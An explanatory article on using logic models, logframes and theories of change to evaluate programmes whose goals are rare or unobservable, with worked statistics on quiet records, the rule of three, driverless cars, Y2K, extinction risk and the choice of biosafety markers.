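# Logic models and theories of change for evaluating work whose target outcome is rare or unobserved

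## Logic models and theories of change explained

A logic model is a diagram or table that links a programme's resources and activities to the results its planners expect, ending with the programme's ultimate goal. A theory of change explains why each step in that sequence should lead to the next and what assumptions this depends on. Charities, foundations, aid agencies and government departments draw up both when they plan a programme, and evaluators then use them to decide what to measure. Both are most useful when the goal is many years off or hard to observe, because they identify earlier steps that evaluators can check.

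### The parts of a logic model

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004), a handbook the American foundation wrote for the organisations it funds, gives a standard layout with five boxes: resources, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. The table splits outcomes into three by time and calls the last box "goal", making seven parts. The right-hand column gives an example of each part for an invented school programme to reduce smoking.

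| Part | What it contains | The smoking programme |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | The money, people and cooperation available | A grant, a lesson plan, teachers' hours, the schools' consent |
| Activities | What the programme does with them | Training teachers; teaching pupils how friends and advertising push them to smoke |
| Outputs | What the activities directly produce | 40 trained teachers; 15 lessons for each of 2,000 pupils |
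| Short-term outcomes | The first changes in people | Pupils can refuse a cigarette and intend not to smoke |
| Intermediate outcomes | Changes that follow from those | Fewer of them smoke when they leave school |
| Long-term outcomes | Changes that last | Fewer of them smoke as adults |
| Goal | The final outcome that justifies the rest | Fewer of them fall ill and die from smoking |

The foundation reads such a model from left to right as a series of if-then statements, using more tentative wording for the later steps. A programme with resources "can" carry out its activities, while wider changes "might" follow if participants benefit. The hedging seems right, because a competent manager can more or less guarantee only that the 15 lessons take place. Whether the pupils who attended smoke less at eighteen depends on the pupils, and whether that saves lives depends on what they do over the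 next fifty years.

Kellogg's timetable allows one to three years for short-term outcomes, four to six for longer-term ones and seven to ten for impact, which often comes after the funding has ended. Deaths from smoking take longer than that to appear, but a patient evaluator could still count them. *Assessing the Impact of a Health Education Anti-Smoking Program for Students* reports that tobacco accounted for about 8.71 million deaths in 2019, or 15.4 per cent of all deaths worldwide. It also reports that over 80 per cent of adults who smoke heavily already did so as adolescents, which is the main reason for working in schools.

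A model also needs to state its assumptions and external factors. An assumption is a condition that must hold for one step to lead to the next, such as that teachers teach the lessons as written or that pupils take up smoking mostly because of their friends. An external factor is something outside the programme that may help or hinder it, such as a rise in tobacco tax or a new nicotine product. *How We Model Matters* (Lemire, Porowski and Mumma, 2023), a guide for evaluators, reproduces a model that marks each external factor with a plus or a minus sign. Many models omit both assumptions and external factors, so readers cannot tell which arrows the planners were worried about.

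### The logical framework

The logical framework, or logframe, is an older, related tool. In 1969 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) asked consultants to examine how it evaluated its projects. Their own manual, Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), lists three faults they found. Projects had many objectives that were not clearly tied to their activities, so evaluators could not compare the plan with the result. Managers had to justify projects by their ultimate benefits but would not take responsibility for those benefits, since too much lay outside their control, and they ended up taking responsibility for no results at all. Without clear targets, evaluators relied on their own ideas of what was good, which led to more argument than improvement.

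The consultants' remedy was a one-page table with four rows and four columns. The rows, from the bottom up, are inputs (resources and activities together), outputs, purpose and goal. The purpose is the main change the project should bring about, and the goal is a broader aim it contributes to. The columns, from left to right, are objectives, indicators (observable conditions that would show success), means of verification (where the evidence will come from) and assumptions. For the smoking programme, the purpose row might give the objective that fewer pupils smoke at eighteen, the indicator that the share who smoked in the past month falls from 20 to 15 per cent within five years, an anonymous survey backed by breath tests as the means of verification, and the assumption that cigarettes do not get cheaper. USAID tested the format in 1970 and introduced it in 30 country programmes over that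 year and the next.

The table settled the dispute about responsibility by setting different standards for outputs and purpose. Managers must deliver the outputs or explain why they failed. To achieve the purpose, they need only do what a reasonable person would do, because the idea that the outputs will lead to the purpose is a hypothesis and may turn out false. Outputs therefore cannot serve as evidence that the purpose was achieved, though Practical Concepts Incorporated found that planners constantly used them that way. For example, a new school building and trained teachers do not show that education has improved.

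The manual is equally strict about assumptions. In one example, a rice project depends on "adequate" rain. Planners should find out how much rain the crop needs and in which months, then check the rainfall records. If rainfall was well below that level in eight of the last twenty years, they should add irrigation, lower the target or drop the project.

Gasper (2000) reported in *Logical Frameworks*, a review of the logframe's record, that nearly all aid agencies used it by then and most made it compulsory. In practice, he found, staff filled the boxes with relevant-sounding text, often for projects they had already designed, and paid little attention to whether one row followed from another. Failure to update the table afterwards was common enough to be nicknamed "lock-frame". Careful users can avoid these problems, but even a well-kept logframe records the conditions a step needs without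 giving any reason to expect the step to work. According to USAID's *Logical Framework Modifications Based on Experience*, the framework offers no guidance on proven strategies.

### The theory of change

American foundations faced that gap in the early 1990s, after they began funding comprehensive community initiatives, programmes that worked on schooling, health, housing and jobs together in one poor neighbourhood. Shelterforce (1996), a community-development magazine, reported as many as 50 of these initiatives, up from a handful in the late 1980s. Their funders and directors met at a roundtable of the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, and evaluation was one of the problems they shared.

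Evaluation scholar Carol Weiss explained in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) why the usual statistics were inadequate for evaluating neighbourhood programmes. Figures for a whole neighbourhood barely change when a programme reaches only a few residents. If they do change, the cause may be an influx of jobs or a new government scheme. Nobody knew how long results should take to appear, so an evaluator who saw no change could not tell whether the programme had failed or needed more time.

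Weiss's alternative was to have the people who run a programme spell out their assumptions in small steps, and then to collect evidence on each step. Her example was job training for disadvantaged young people, which she broke into fifteen steps. The steps include young people hearing about the course, signing up and attending regularly; the trainers being good; the trainees learning both the skills and the habits of work; jobs with adequate pay existing nearby; and employers hiring the trainees, who then stay in their jobs. If each step independently had a 95 per cent chance of holding, all fifteen would hold less than half the time. Weiss thought that failures at these steps helped explain why even the best of these programmes raised employment by only perhaps 5 to 10 per cent.

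Small steps also show where a programme went wrong. If pupils in the smoking programme learn to refuse cigarettes but smoke anyway, the teaching worked and the theory about why they smoke was wrong. Better teaching would then waste money. *Ensuring that a school-based smoking cessation program for adolescents is successful* describes part of the theory behind TABADO, a French scheme to help adolescents quit. Its designers thought smokers would enrol if the sessions were free, voluntary and kept confidential from parents. An evaluator can check that reasoning within weeks, before anyone has quit.

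Weiss warned that practitioners often work by intuition and may discover, when pressed, that they hold conflicting theories. A loosely worded theory can fit any evidence unless its proponents also state what it rules out. Programmes can also work by several routes at once. A counsellor, for example, may help a young woman through insight, by example, or by telling her about a job, so the programme may still succeed if one step fails. Weiss advised evaluators to follow several causal chains and to abandon each only when the evidence showed that its effects had petered out. This is sensible advice, but it also lets defenders of a failing programme appeal to another chain when one breaks.

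The Kellogg guide met a more everyday need. Funders were pressing charities to prove that they were effective, and W.K. Kellogg Foundation staff wanted tools that grantees could use themselves. The guide began with a request from a programme director, Blas Santos, on behalf of grantees in Latin America and the Caribbean. Logic models were not new. The University of Wisconsin Extension's *Background Information on Logic Models* traces the term to a 1979 book by the evaluator Joseph Wholey, with forerunners in the 1960s and 1970s. The Extension's own version grew largely out of a 1993 law that made American federal agencies report on results. Kellogg mostly added practical help through exercises, checklists and blank templates.

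"Logic model" and "theory of change" have never had settled definitions. For Lemire and colleagues, a logic model merely lists the parts and a theory of change specifies how they connect, though they admit that people use the terms interchangeably. In the textbook chapter *Representing the intervention*, by contrast, the arrows of a logic model are causal claims. Kellogg treats the theory-based diagram as one type of logic model, and INTRAC's *The logical framework* (2024) lists "a linear theory of change" among the many uses of a logframe. The Community Tool Box's *Developing a Logic Model or Theory of Change* warns that some fields place outcomes before impacts and others do the reverse. Whatever a document is called, it is worth checking whether it gives reasons for its arrows.

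### Markers and the counterfactual

Learning whether a school smoking programme worked would take fifty years, so the people running it use a marker, an observable earlier outcome, to judge progress towards a goal they cannot yet measure. Possible markers include smoking at eighteen and skill at refusing cigarettes. Evaluators commonly find possible markers by working back from the goal.

A marker has to meet a stricter requirement than an indicator in a logframe. An indicator only has to show that the project has reached the objective in its own row. Practical Concepts Incorporated compared it to a thermometer, which shows that water is hot but does not heat it. A marker has to provide evidence about a higher row, and it can do so only if the assumed causal links between the two rows are real.

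Two questions therefore arise about any marker. Did the programme move it? And does moving it advance the goal?

To judge whether the programme changed the marker, evaluators need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the programme. Nobody can observe this directly, so evaluators estimate it, most simply from a control group of similar people who did not take part. *Nicotine Dependence as a Mediator of Project EX's Effects* reports on a school programme against tobacco use. Participants' average score for nicotine dependence barely changed over a year, from 26.15 to 26.48, while the control group's rose from 25.75 to 28.44. Participants may well have ended up less dependent than they would have been without the programme, although their scores alone would suggest it had no effect. This conclusion is tentative because only about half of the pupils were still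 in the study after a year, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

A much larger trial found no such benefit. The Hutchinson Smoking Prevention Project ran in Washington State from 1984 to 1999. It randomly assigned 40 school districts, with 8,388 pupils, and taught those in the programme from grade 3 to grade 12 how to handle social pressure to smoke. According to *Comparing effects of tobacco use prevention modalities*, the trial found no significant overall difference in smoking. Because smoking, the marker, did not change, the evidence linking smoking to disease could not be used to argue that the programme prevented disease.

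A programme can also improve an early marker without changing the later outcome. In the "Smokefree Class" competition, which began in Finland in 1989, school classes that report not smoking for six months enter a draw for prizes such as trips abroad. Early studies found a small immediate effect. They were not randomised and many schools dropped out, so the effect may have been smaller than it seemed. *The promise of long-term effectiveness of school-based smoking prevention programs* reports that all three long-term follow-ups, at between 12 and 18 months, found that the effect had not lasted. *School-based smoking prevention programs with the promise of long-term effects* (Flay, 2009) concludes that longer programmes, with 15 or more sessions over several years, including some in high school, can cut the number of pupils who start smoking by 25 to 30 per cent. Flay reviewed only programmes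 that had already shown short-term effects, so the figure does not show what an average school programme achieves.

Researchers sometimes turn the two questions into formal tests. *Improving adherence to web-based cessation programs*, the plan for a trial of online help for smokers, includes both. Its "Action Theory test" checks whether the programme changed the intermediate step, which here is how faithfully people used the website. Its "Conceptual Theory test" checks whether that change predicted quitting, beyond any direct effect of the programme. The researchers conclude that the programme worked by that route only if both tests hold. Medical statisticians set a stricter standard for using a marker in place of the outcome itself, and they call a marker that meets it a surrogate.

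Sometimes earlier research has already settled whether the marker advances the goal. Weiss pointed out that evaluators of programmes to help people quit smoking check whether participants quit without measuring their health, because the benefits of quitting are beyond dispute. Evaluators can do this only because smokers fall ill in very large numbers and researchers spent decades comparing those who quit with those who did not. Where nobody has ever observed the goal, no such research exists, and the case for the marker rests largely on the theory of change.

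## Outcomes that are delayed, rare or never seen

Researchers could count the smokers who fell ill. For other goals, they cannot count the outcome, and which evidence they lack depends on why they cannot count it.

| Outcome | Example | What the evaluator lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Adult earnings after a childhood treatment | An answer in time to change the programme |
| Rare but recurring | Air crashes, terrorist attacks | Enough events under any one programme to show a change |
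| Without precedent | A war fought with thousands of nuclear weapons | A past rate, and any observed link between earlier steps and the outcome |
| Possibly prevented | Computer failures in January 2000 | A way to tell a success from a false alarm |
| Fatal to the evaluators | Human extinction | Any record of the failures |

One outcome can sit in several rows. A pandemic that killed everyone would be unprecedented and would also leave nobody to study it.

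Delayed outcomes are easier to evaluate than rare or unseen ones. In 1998 a charity began treating children for intestinal worms in 75 Kenyan primary schools, starting in some schools two or three years before others. Hamory and colleagues (2021), in *Twenty-Year Economic Impacts of Deworming*, found that pupils from the earlier schools earned about 13 per cent more per hour as adults. The finding came two decades too late to inform funding decisions in 1998, but the researchers still had a comparison group and wages to measure. A rare outcome may not occur at all in twenty years, which would leave evaluators with nothing to measure.

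### How little a quiet record shows

Suppose that a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, and that a programme has either halved this risk or done nothing. Ten years pass without a disaster. If the programme halved the risk, the chance of ten quiet years was 0.995^10, or about 0.951. If it did nothing, the chance was 0.99^10, or about 0.904. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one explanation over the other:

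0.951 / 0.904 ≈ 1.05

Someone who began undecided between the two explanations should now put the chance that the programme worked at 51 per cent.

A ratio of 20 would move the same person to about 95 per cent. Each quiet year multiplies the ratio by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, so the number of years needed, t, comes from

(0.995 / 0.99)^t = 20

t = ln 20 / ln(0.995 / 0.99) ≈ 2.996 / 0.00504 ≈ 595

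Even a programme that removed the risk entirely would need about 298 quiet years to reach the same ratio. A disaster would be weak evidence too. It is twice as likely in a given year if the programme did nothing as it is if the programme halved the risk, so it would cancel the evidence from about 138 quiet years, but the programme could still have worked.

These calculations depend on the number of trials, which can accumulate faster than one a year. Sixty chemical plants, each with an independent 1 per cent annual risk, would accumulate 600 plant-years in a decade. Air crashes are rare per flight, but airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so investigators can see whether safety is improving. Evaluators of a programme to prevent a global catastrophe, however, have only one world to observe.

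The "rule of three" estimates how high the chance of an event could plausibly be when none has been recorded. If the chance in each trial is p, the chance of no events in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95 per cent confidence bound on p is the value at which this equals 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the bound is about 3/n. After 300 years without an event, it is about 1 per cent a year. After ten years it is 30 per cent (26 by the exact formula), which is too high to be reassuring. A record with no events becomes useful evidence against a given rate once that rate would have been expected to produce about three events.

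### Driverless cars and aircraft software

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no more deadly than human drivers, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, a distance equal to three divided by the human death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

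That calculation is the easy case because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating the cars' true death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. An 80 per cent chance of detecting that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, if they were, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, and a 5 per cent improvement would take 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also treated the human death rate as fixed and known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. By contrast, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars matched the human rate of reported injuries, and the fleet could drive that far in two months.

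Real fleets are now larger than the imaginary one. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It estimates that its cars had 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 3 crashes against 58. These are the company's own figures, but IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, also reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars had 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles. The cars keep to pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), so neither comparison covers all American driving.

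Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles by March 2026, and explained that it gave no separate figure for fatal crashes because this was too little driving for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human driving over that distance would have led to only two or three deaths. A large reduction in serious crashes makes fewer deaths very likely, but this is an inference. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together partly because a system that caused deaths but few serious injuries would otherwise look much safer than it was.

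Aircraft software faces a far harsher standard. Regulators expected the flight controls of the Airbus A320 to suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what testing could say about such a claim. Suppose that a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that the tester began with no view about its failure rate, treating all rates as equally plausible. The chance that it will run for a further t hours without failing is then

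t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a thousand hours without failure give even odds of a thousand more and very little assurance about a billion. Testers could reach the required confidence only by running the system for an impossibly long time or by starting with strong reasons to trust it. Littlewood and Strigini considered other grounds for trust, such as mathematical proof and independently written backup programs, and concluded that none could support a figure this extreme.

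The same formula applies to the introduction of driverless cars. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), companies commonly start small and expand if no surprises occur. This is sensible, but if a company has driven one million clean miles and knows nothing else about its cars, the chance that the next nine million will also be clean is only one in ten. The record is even weaker evidence after a software update, because an earlier version drove those miles.

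### Programmes against violent extremism

Governments fund programmes that try to stop people from becoming terrorists or to help former extremists leave violence behind. Attacks recur, so a country can count them, but a single programme works with few people, most of whom would never have attacked anyone. Suppose a programme has 200 participants, each of whom would have a 1 per cent chance of later violence without it. If the programme does nothing, there is a 13 per cent chance that all 200 stay peaceful. If it halves the risk, the chance is 37 per cent. That outcome is therefore less than three times as likely with a programme that halves the risk as with one that does nothing, and even this comparison assumes that the evaluators knew the 1 per cent in advance.

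Lewis, Marsden and Copeland (2020) found in *Evaluating Programmes to Prevent and Counter Extremism* that researchers did not fully understand the ordinary rate at which convicted extremists reoffend, so a low rate after a programme is hard to interpret. The problem is worse for schemes that step in early. Evaluators of Channel, a British scheme for people thought to be at risk of being drawn into terrorism, would have to show that its participants would otherwise have turned violent, which Lewis and colleagues call "measuring a negative".

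Most evaluations have not got that far. Of 48 released between 2013 and 2018, 33 had no clear evaluation approach. The most common type of study takes one measurement after the programme has ended, with no baseline and no comparison group. Control groups are ethically difficult because evaluators would have to withhold help from people who may be dangerous. One way around this is to give everyone the programme but start some people later, much as the Kenyan schools did. The comparison lasts only until the second group starts, which leaves little time to observe something as rare as terrorism.

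Researchers have managed to run randomised trials of programmes that address a broad public. In one, 2,156 people took part in workshops run by former extremists. A random half answered questions before the workshop, on matters such as whether political violence is legitimate, and the rest answered them afterwards. The first group's answers showed what attitudes would have been without the workshop. A trial like this can detect a change in what people say on the day, but not whether any of them would have joined a violent group or still might.

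Lewis and colleagues suggest more structured guesswork when no comparison group is possible. Evaluators list the ways events might have gone without the programme, discard the highly improbable ones, and prefer scenarios that need few extra events, since each one adds room for error. They then rank the possible outcomes by likelihood. Critics can at least see which assumption they dispute, but nobody can check the scenarios against what would have happened without the programme.

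Evaluators usually fall back on measuring markers instead. Wilder Research, in its 2014 tip sheet *Evaluating Prevention Programs*, considers this reasonable if research supports the programme's theory. Lewis and colleagues report that for extremism, the link between the outcome and markers such as employment or coping skills is often unclear. A government practitioner writing for CREST, the British research centre that published their review, nonetheless calls a theory of change the one non-negotiable part of any evaluation.

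### Outcomes without precedent

Terrorism researchers can study past attacks, but no war has been fought with thousands of nuclear weapons. Evaluators therefore have no observed rate that a programme could lower, and they cannot test prevention by comparing countries that did more to prevent such a war with those that did less.

The rule of three still gives an upper bound on the yearly risk. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. Dividing three by 77 puts the bound at about 4 per cent, and at that rate a war would be more likely than not within twenty years. The record is also compatible with a risk close to zero.

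Even that weak bound depends on treating all 77 years as repetitions of the same trial, so that 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, counts the same as 1995. This assumption is much less reasonable for a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence, because the systems that might cause one are new or do not exist yet, and the years before they existed are no evidence of how large the risk is. Evaluators have to rely on other evidence, such as near misses, and on the theory of change.

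### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could read 2000 as 1900. In the late 1990s engineers warned of failures in banking, electricity and air traffic control, and governments and companies paid to find and repair the faulty code. Gartner, a consultancy, put the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion. The US Department of Commerce estimated American spending at about $100 billion.

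Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Some failures were serious, such as in Sheffield, England, where a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But power stayed on and aircraft kept flying. The US Senate's committee on the Y2K computer problem titled its final report *Y2K Aftermath: Crisis Averted* (2000), which was one possible explanation for why so little had failed.

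If Y2K repairs averted a crisis, countries that made fewer repairs should have suffered more. Observers had singled out Italy, Russia and South Korea as badly behind, but none of them had serious trouble. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin used such comparisons to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary and that many organisations could have waited for systems to fail before fixing them.

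Defenders of the effort reply that countries that spent less often relied less on computers. These countries also started late, when software companies had already written the corrections and engineers knew which systems mattered. An Italian firm that installed a corrected American program benefited from work that others had paid for. The countries that spent less therefore resemble a contaminated control group in an experiment, because they received part of the treatment.

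Both readings remain plausible because each can explain why January was quiet in both groups of countries. The comparison still somewhat favours Quiggin's reading, since a severe threat should have caused failures in at least a few of the countries that lagged behind. It cannot show how much of the work was wasted. Engineers probably repaired some dangerous faults while organisations spent large sums on trivial ones.

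Organisations could have collected better evidence at the time by running an unrepaired copy of a system with the clock set forward, recording what broke, and estimating the damage if nobody had stepped in. Many engineers ran tests like this to find faults. If organisations had kept and published a representative set of the results, evaluators could have estimated what the repairs prevented without relying on how little went wrong afterwards. Prevention programmes can seldom test everything that would happen without them, but where they can test part of the threat, they should collect that evidence before making repairs.

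### Records that only survivors can read

However well they plan, evaluators can never find human extinction in the historical record, because people can examine their history only if they are still alive. This is a form of survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that remain. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this version the "anthropic shadow" in *Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks*.

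For example, suppose 100 planets with intelligent life each face a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that only one civilisation in ten survives. Fifty civilisations escape the disaster and five survive it. Of the 55 that remain, five, or 9 per cent, have had the disaster. A historian who estimated the risk from the survivors alone would put it at 9 per cent instead of 50. The error is larger for deadlier disasters, so a history without a disaster is least reassuring about the deadliest kinds.

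The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that nobody can discover an extinction in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates of risk drawn from the historical record. The value of a clean history as evidence depends on whether people may also count their own survival as evidence. Suppose a civilisation with a clean history compares the 50 per cent risk with a 1 per cent risk. The chance of surviving with a clean history is 0.99 under the low risk and 0.5 under the high one, so the evidence favours the low risk by a ratio of about 2. If the civilisation instead takes its survival for granted, and asks only what share of survivors would have a clean history, the figures are 0.999 and 0.909. The ratio is then only 1.1, which makes the history almost worthless as evidence.

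Taking survival for granted seems wrong in ordinary cases. In a story by the philosopher John Leslie, fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could not have noticed any other result, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Defenders of the shadow can reply that with enough planets some civilisation was bound to survive, whatever the risk, so the existence of survivors is no evidence about the risk. But members of a surviving civilisation also know that their own civilisation survived, which was more likely if the risk was low. The critics' argument seems stronger, though philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

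Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction*, used the fact that humans have existed for at least 200,000 years to estimate the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. They concluded that this risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000, and that survivorship bias was unlikely to change these limits much. The rule of three gives a similar limit of about 1 in 67,000. Their estimate does not cover human-made dangers, because most of those 200,000 years passed before anyone could build a nuclear weapon or alter a virus.

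## Choosing markers by working back from the goal

Staff who plan a programme forwards usually start from what they already do and look for reasons why it should help. *Theory of Change Technical Papers* (Taplin, Clark and colleagues, 2013) describes a charity that seeks more media coverage of children without health insurance. The charity expects this to raise public awareness, which should interest policymakers and lead to policy changes that get more children insured. Every step is plausible, yet nobody has asked whether a lack of media attention keeps children uninsured. In backward mapping, planners begin with the goal, work out what would have to happen first, and choose their activities last.

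### Mapping a biosafety programme

A hypothetical programme trains 1,000 staff in 20 laboratories to handle dangerous viruses and bacteria safely. Its planners start by stating the goal as a condition: no outbreak starts in any of the laboratories. Taplin and colleagues want every outcome written as a condition, not as an activity such as "distribute leaflets".

The planners then ask what must be true just before the goal. A worker can start an outbreak only after catching an infection at work, so the previous step is fewer infections among staff. Infections follow exposures, such as a needle injury or a breath of contaminated air, so the step before that is fewer exposures. Exposures fall if staff follow correct containment practice, such as working inside a safety cabinet and removing gloves without touching the outside. Staff can do this only if someone has taught them how. Training is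 something the programme can provide, so the planners stop there. Read forwards, the chain is:

training → correct containment practice → fewer exposures → fewer infections → no outbreak from a laboratory

Taplin and colleagues ask whether the steps before an outcome are each necessary and together sufficient. These steps are not sufficient, because a virus can also leave a laboratory in waste water, in an escaped animal or through theft. The planners should draw those routes too, perhaps in grey to show that somebody else must deal with them. Otherwise a reader could think that perfect glove removal also protects against a leaking drain.

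Planners next identify the assumption on each arrow. *Does this policy work here?* (Cartwright, Munro and Kelters, 2025), a guide to using evidence in policy, lists four things to look for: support factors, which must be present for a cause to work; derailers, which stop it; detractors, which weaken it; and safeguards, which keep derailers and detractors away. Its main example is a tax on sugary drinks. Higher prices reduce sales only if shoppers notice the rise and mind it more than they value the drink. In Barbados the government presented its tax as a health measure, so the price could also work by reminding shoppers of the health warnings. For that to happen, shoppers must remember the warnings and care about their health. Planners therefore need to know how a cause is supposed to work before they can list its assumptions.

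The support factors for the arrow from training to correct practice include working safety cabinets and enough time to use them. A supervisor who rewards speed could derail this step, and unannounced checks might be a safeguard.

Finally, the planners choose which outcomes to measure. Measuring all of them is usually too expensive, so Taplin and colleagues suggest giving priority to those that must occur for the theory to hold. For each indicator, the planners should specify who will change, how many of them, by how much and by when. For example, an indicator might be that 90 per cent of staff will remove their gloves without contaminating their hands by the end of the first year.

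### What each marker costs and leaves unproved

Suppose the 20 laboratories together normally have 50 exposures and one infection a year, and cause one outbreak a century. The planners hope to halve all three rates.

| Marker | Yearly cost of measuring it | When a change would show | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff trained | $2,000 for attendance records | Weeks | Every later link |
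| Correct practice | $100,000 for 200 unannounced visits | Months | That better practice prevents exposures, infections and outbreaks |
| Exposures | $150,000 for an officer to collect and check reports | About a year | That fewer exposures mean fewer infections and outbreaks |
| Infections | $300,000 for blood tests | Ten years or more | That fewer infections mean fewer outbreaks |
| Outbreaks | Disease surveillance far beyond the programme's budget | Centuries | No later link |

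Each row also leaves open whether the programme caused the change, which is a separate question.

The delays depend on how often each event occurs. If the programme halves exposures, evaluators should see about 25 in the first year instead of 50, and a count that low would occur by chance far less than once in a thousand years. A fall in infections is harder to detect. Over five years, evaluators would expect five infections without the programme and two or three with it, but a useless programme would still have a one in eight chance of recording two or fewer. For outbreaks, strong evidence that the programme had halved a risk of 1 per cent a year would take about 595 years without an outbreak, as calculated earlier.

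Correct practice and exposures look like the best pair to measure here. Practice changes soon enough for trainers to adjust the course, and exposures are two links from the goal. If practice improves but exposures do not fall, the planners know to doubt the link between the two.

A similar problem arises in *A framework for evaluating implementation, impact, and cost-effectiveness* (2026), which draws on 151 papers to build a logic model for testing sewage and other environmental samples for disease. The model's goals are less infectious disease, a lower risk of biological catastrophe and a more resilient health system. Evaluators can check the first goal against ordinary outbreaks, but they depend on the model's earlier steps to assess the risk of catastrophe.

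### Tests of a good marker

A useful marker lies on the causal path, becomes observable in time, responds to the work and is hard to fake.

A marker can be correlated with the goal without being on the causal path to it. Laboratories with new buildings may have fewer infections because they are rich and well staffed, in which case renovating an old building would not prevent any. A marker is available "in time" if it can be observed before somebody has to decide whether to continue, change or stop the programme. Infections fail this test if the grant lasts three years, because they are too rare to show a change in that period.

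If 98 per cent of staff already use the cabinets correctly, that marker is not very sensitive to training because it can barely rise. A marker can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose staff reported 30 per cent of their 50 exposures before training and 80 per cent of 25 afterwards. The recorded number would rise from 15 to 20 even though the true number had halved. Before using the count, evaluators would need to estimate how many exposures go unreported, for instance by comparing reports with first-aid records.

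Staff can fake good practice during an announced inspection, and almost anyone can sign an attendance sheet. Staff would find it harder to fool an unannounced visitor who dusts their gloves with fluorescent powder and then checks their hands under ultraviolet light.

The tests conflict because quick and cheap markers tend to be furthest from the goal. Planners can combine several markers, and can also rank them by how much each result would change a forecast of the goal.

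### Campbell's and Goodhart's laws

A marker that was hard to fake may become easier to fake once money depends on it, because people then have a reason to try. Writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in the same decade that the more officials rely on a number for decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was meant to monitor. People often summarize both observations as a warning that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring well.

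In Campbell's version, rewarding a marker can also make the outcome itself worse. If the biosafety programme pays a bonus to laboratories that report few exposures, staff may hide accidents. The marker would then improve while exposed workers went without treatment or monitoring, making an outbreak more likely.

Something similar happened in England's Young People's Development Programme, which offered education, arts, sport and mentoring to teenagers whom professionals thought were at risk of pregnancy, drug use or exclusion from school. The government set targets for recruiting and keeping participants, and paid less attention to whether local staff delivered the programme as designed. Some staff filled places with pupils whose schools made them attend the programme instead of lessons.

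Planners can reduce the damage from gaming by auditing a sample of results, using several markers that are hard to fake at the same time, and keeping some of them out of pay and funding decisions. These steps don't remove the incentive to game a marker, because a marker that a funder uses to decide whether to renew grants is a target even if the contract doesn't call it one.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

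A step is necessary if the programme cannot succeed without it, and sufficient if it guarantees success. Most useful markers are necessary at best. If success requires a marker, then missing it reduces the chance of success to zero, while reaching it gives

P(success | marker reached) = P(success) / P(marker reached)

In Weiss's job-training example, failing the first step changes the chance of success far more than achieving it does. The chance that all fifteen steps hold is 46 per cent. If the first step, which is 95 per cent likely, holds, the chance rises to 0.463 / 0.95, or 49 per cent. If it fails, the chance falls to zero. Reaching a marker is more informative the less likely it seemed beforehand. If the first step had been given only an even chance, reaching it would double the chance of success.

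Markers also save time when an early step fails. Global Family Research Project's *Where We've Been and Where We're Going* points out that evaluators can then tell the programme's staff at once, without waiting for later outcomes. When no randomised comparison is possible, reaching each step in the expected order gives some reason to credit the programme. However, British government guidance, the *Magenta Book Annex A analytical methods for use within an evaluation*, warns that theory-based methods give no precise estimate of an effect's size.

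Taplin and colleagues distinguish three causes of a failed step: staff did not carry out the work as planned, an assumption was false, or the theory lacked a necessary step. Knowing that a step failed is not enough to tell which cause applies.

Few steps are strictly necessary to reach the goal. A laboratory might cut exposures by giving the dangerous work to robots, even if its staff learned nothing from the course. Evaluators should say whether a marker is necessary for the goal or only for the approach the programme has chosen. When a marker is missed, they should also check whether it was measured badly.

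### Objections to the diagrams

Critics complain that the arrows in a logic model make weak reasoning look finished. Astbury and Leeuw (2010) found in *Unpacking Black Boxes* that evaluators too often confuse a programme's activities with the mechanism by which it works. In their example, from Weiss, contraceptive counselling precedes a fall in pregnancies. Counselling is the activity, but the mechanism might be new knowledge, greater confidence with partners or a weaker taboo, and an arrow from counselling to fewer pregnancies doesn't show which. The World Bank's *Evaluation of International Development Interventions* adds that some parts of theories of change are untestable, and that the theories often omit rival explanations, which leaves them prone to confirmation bias.

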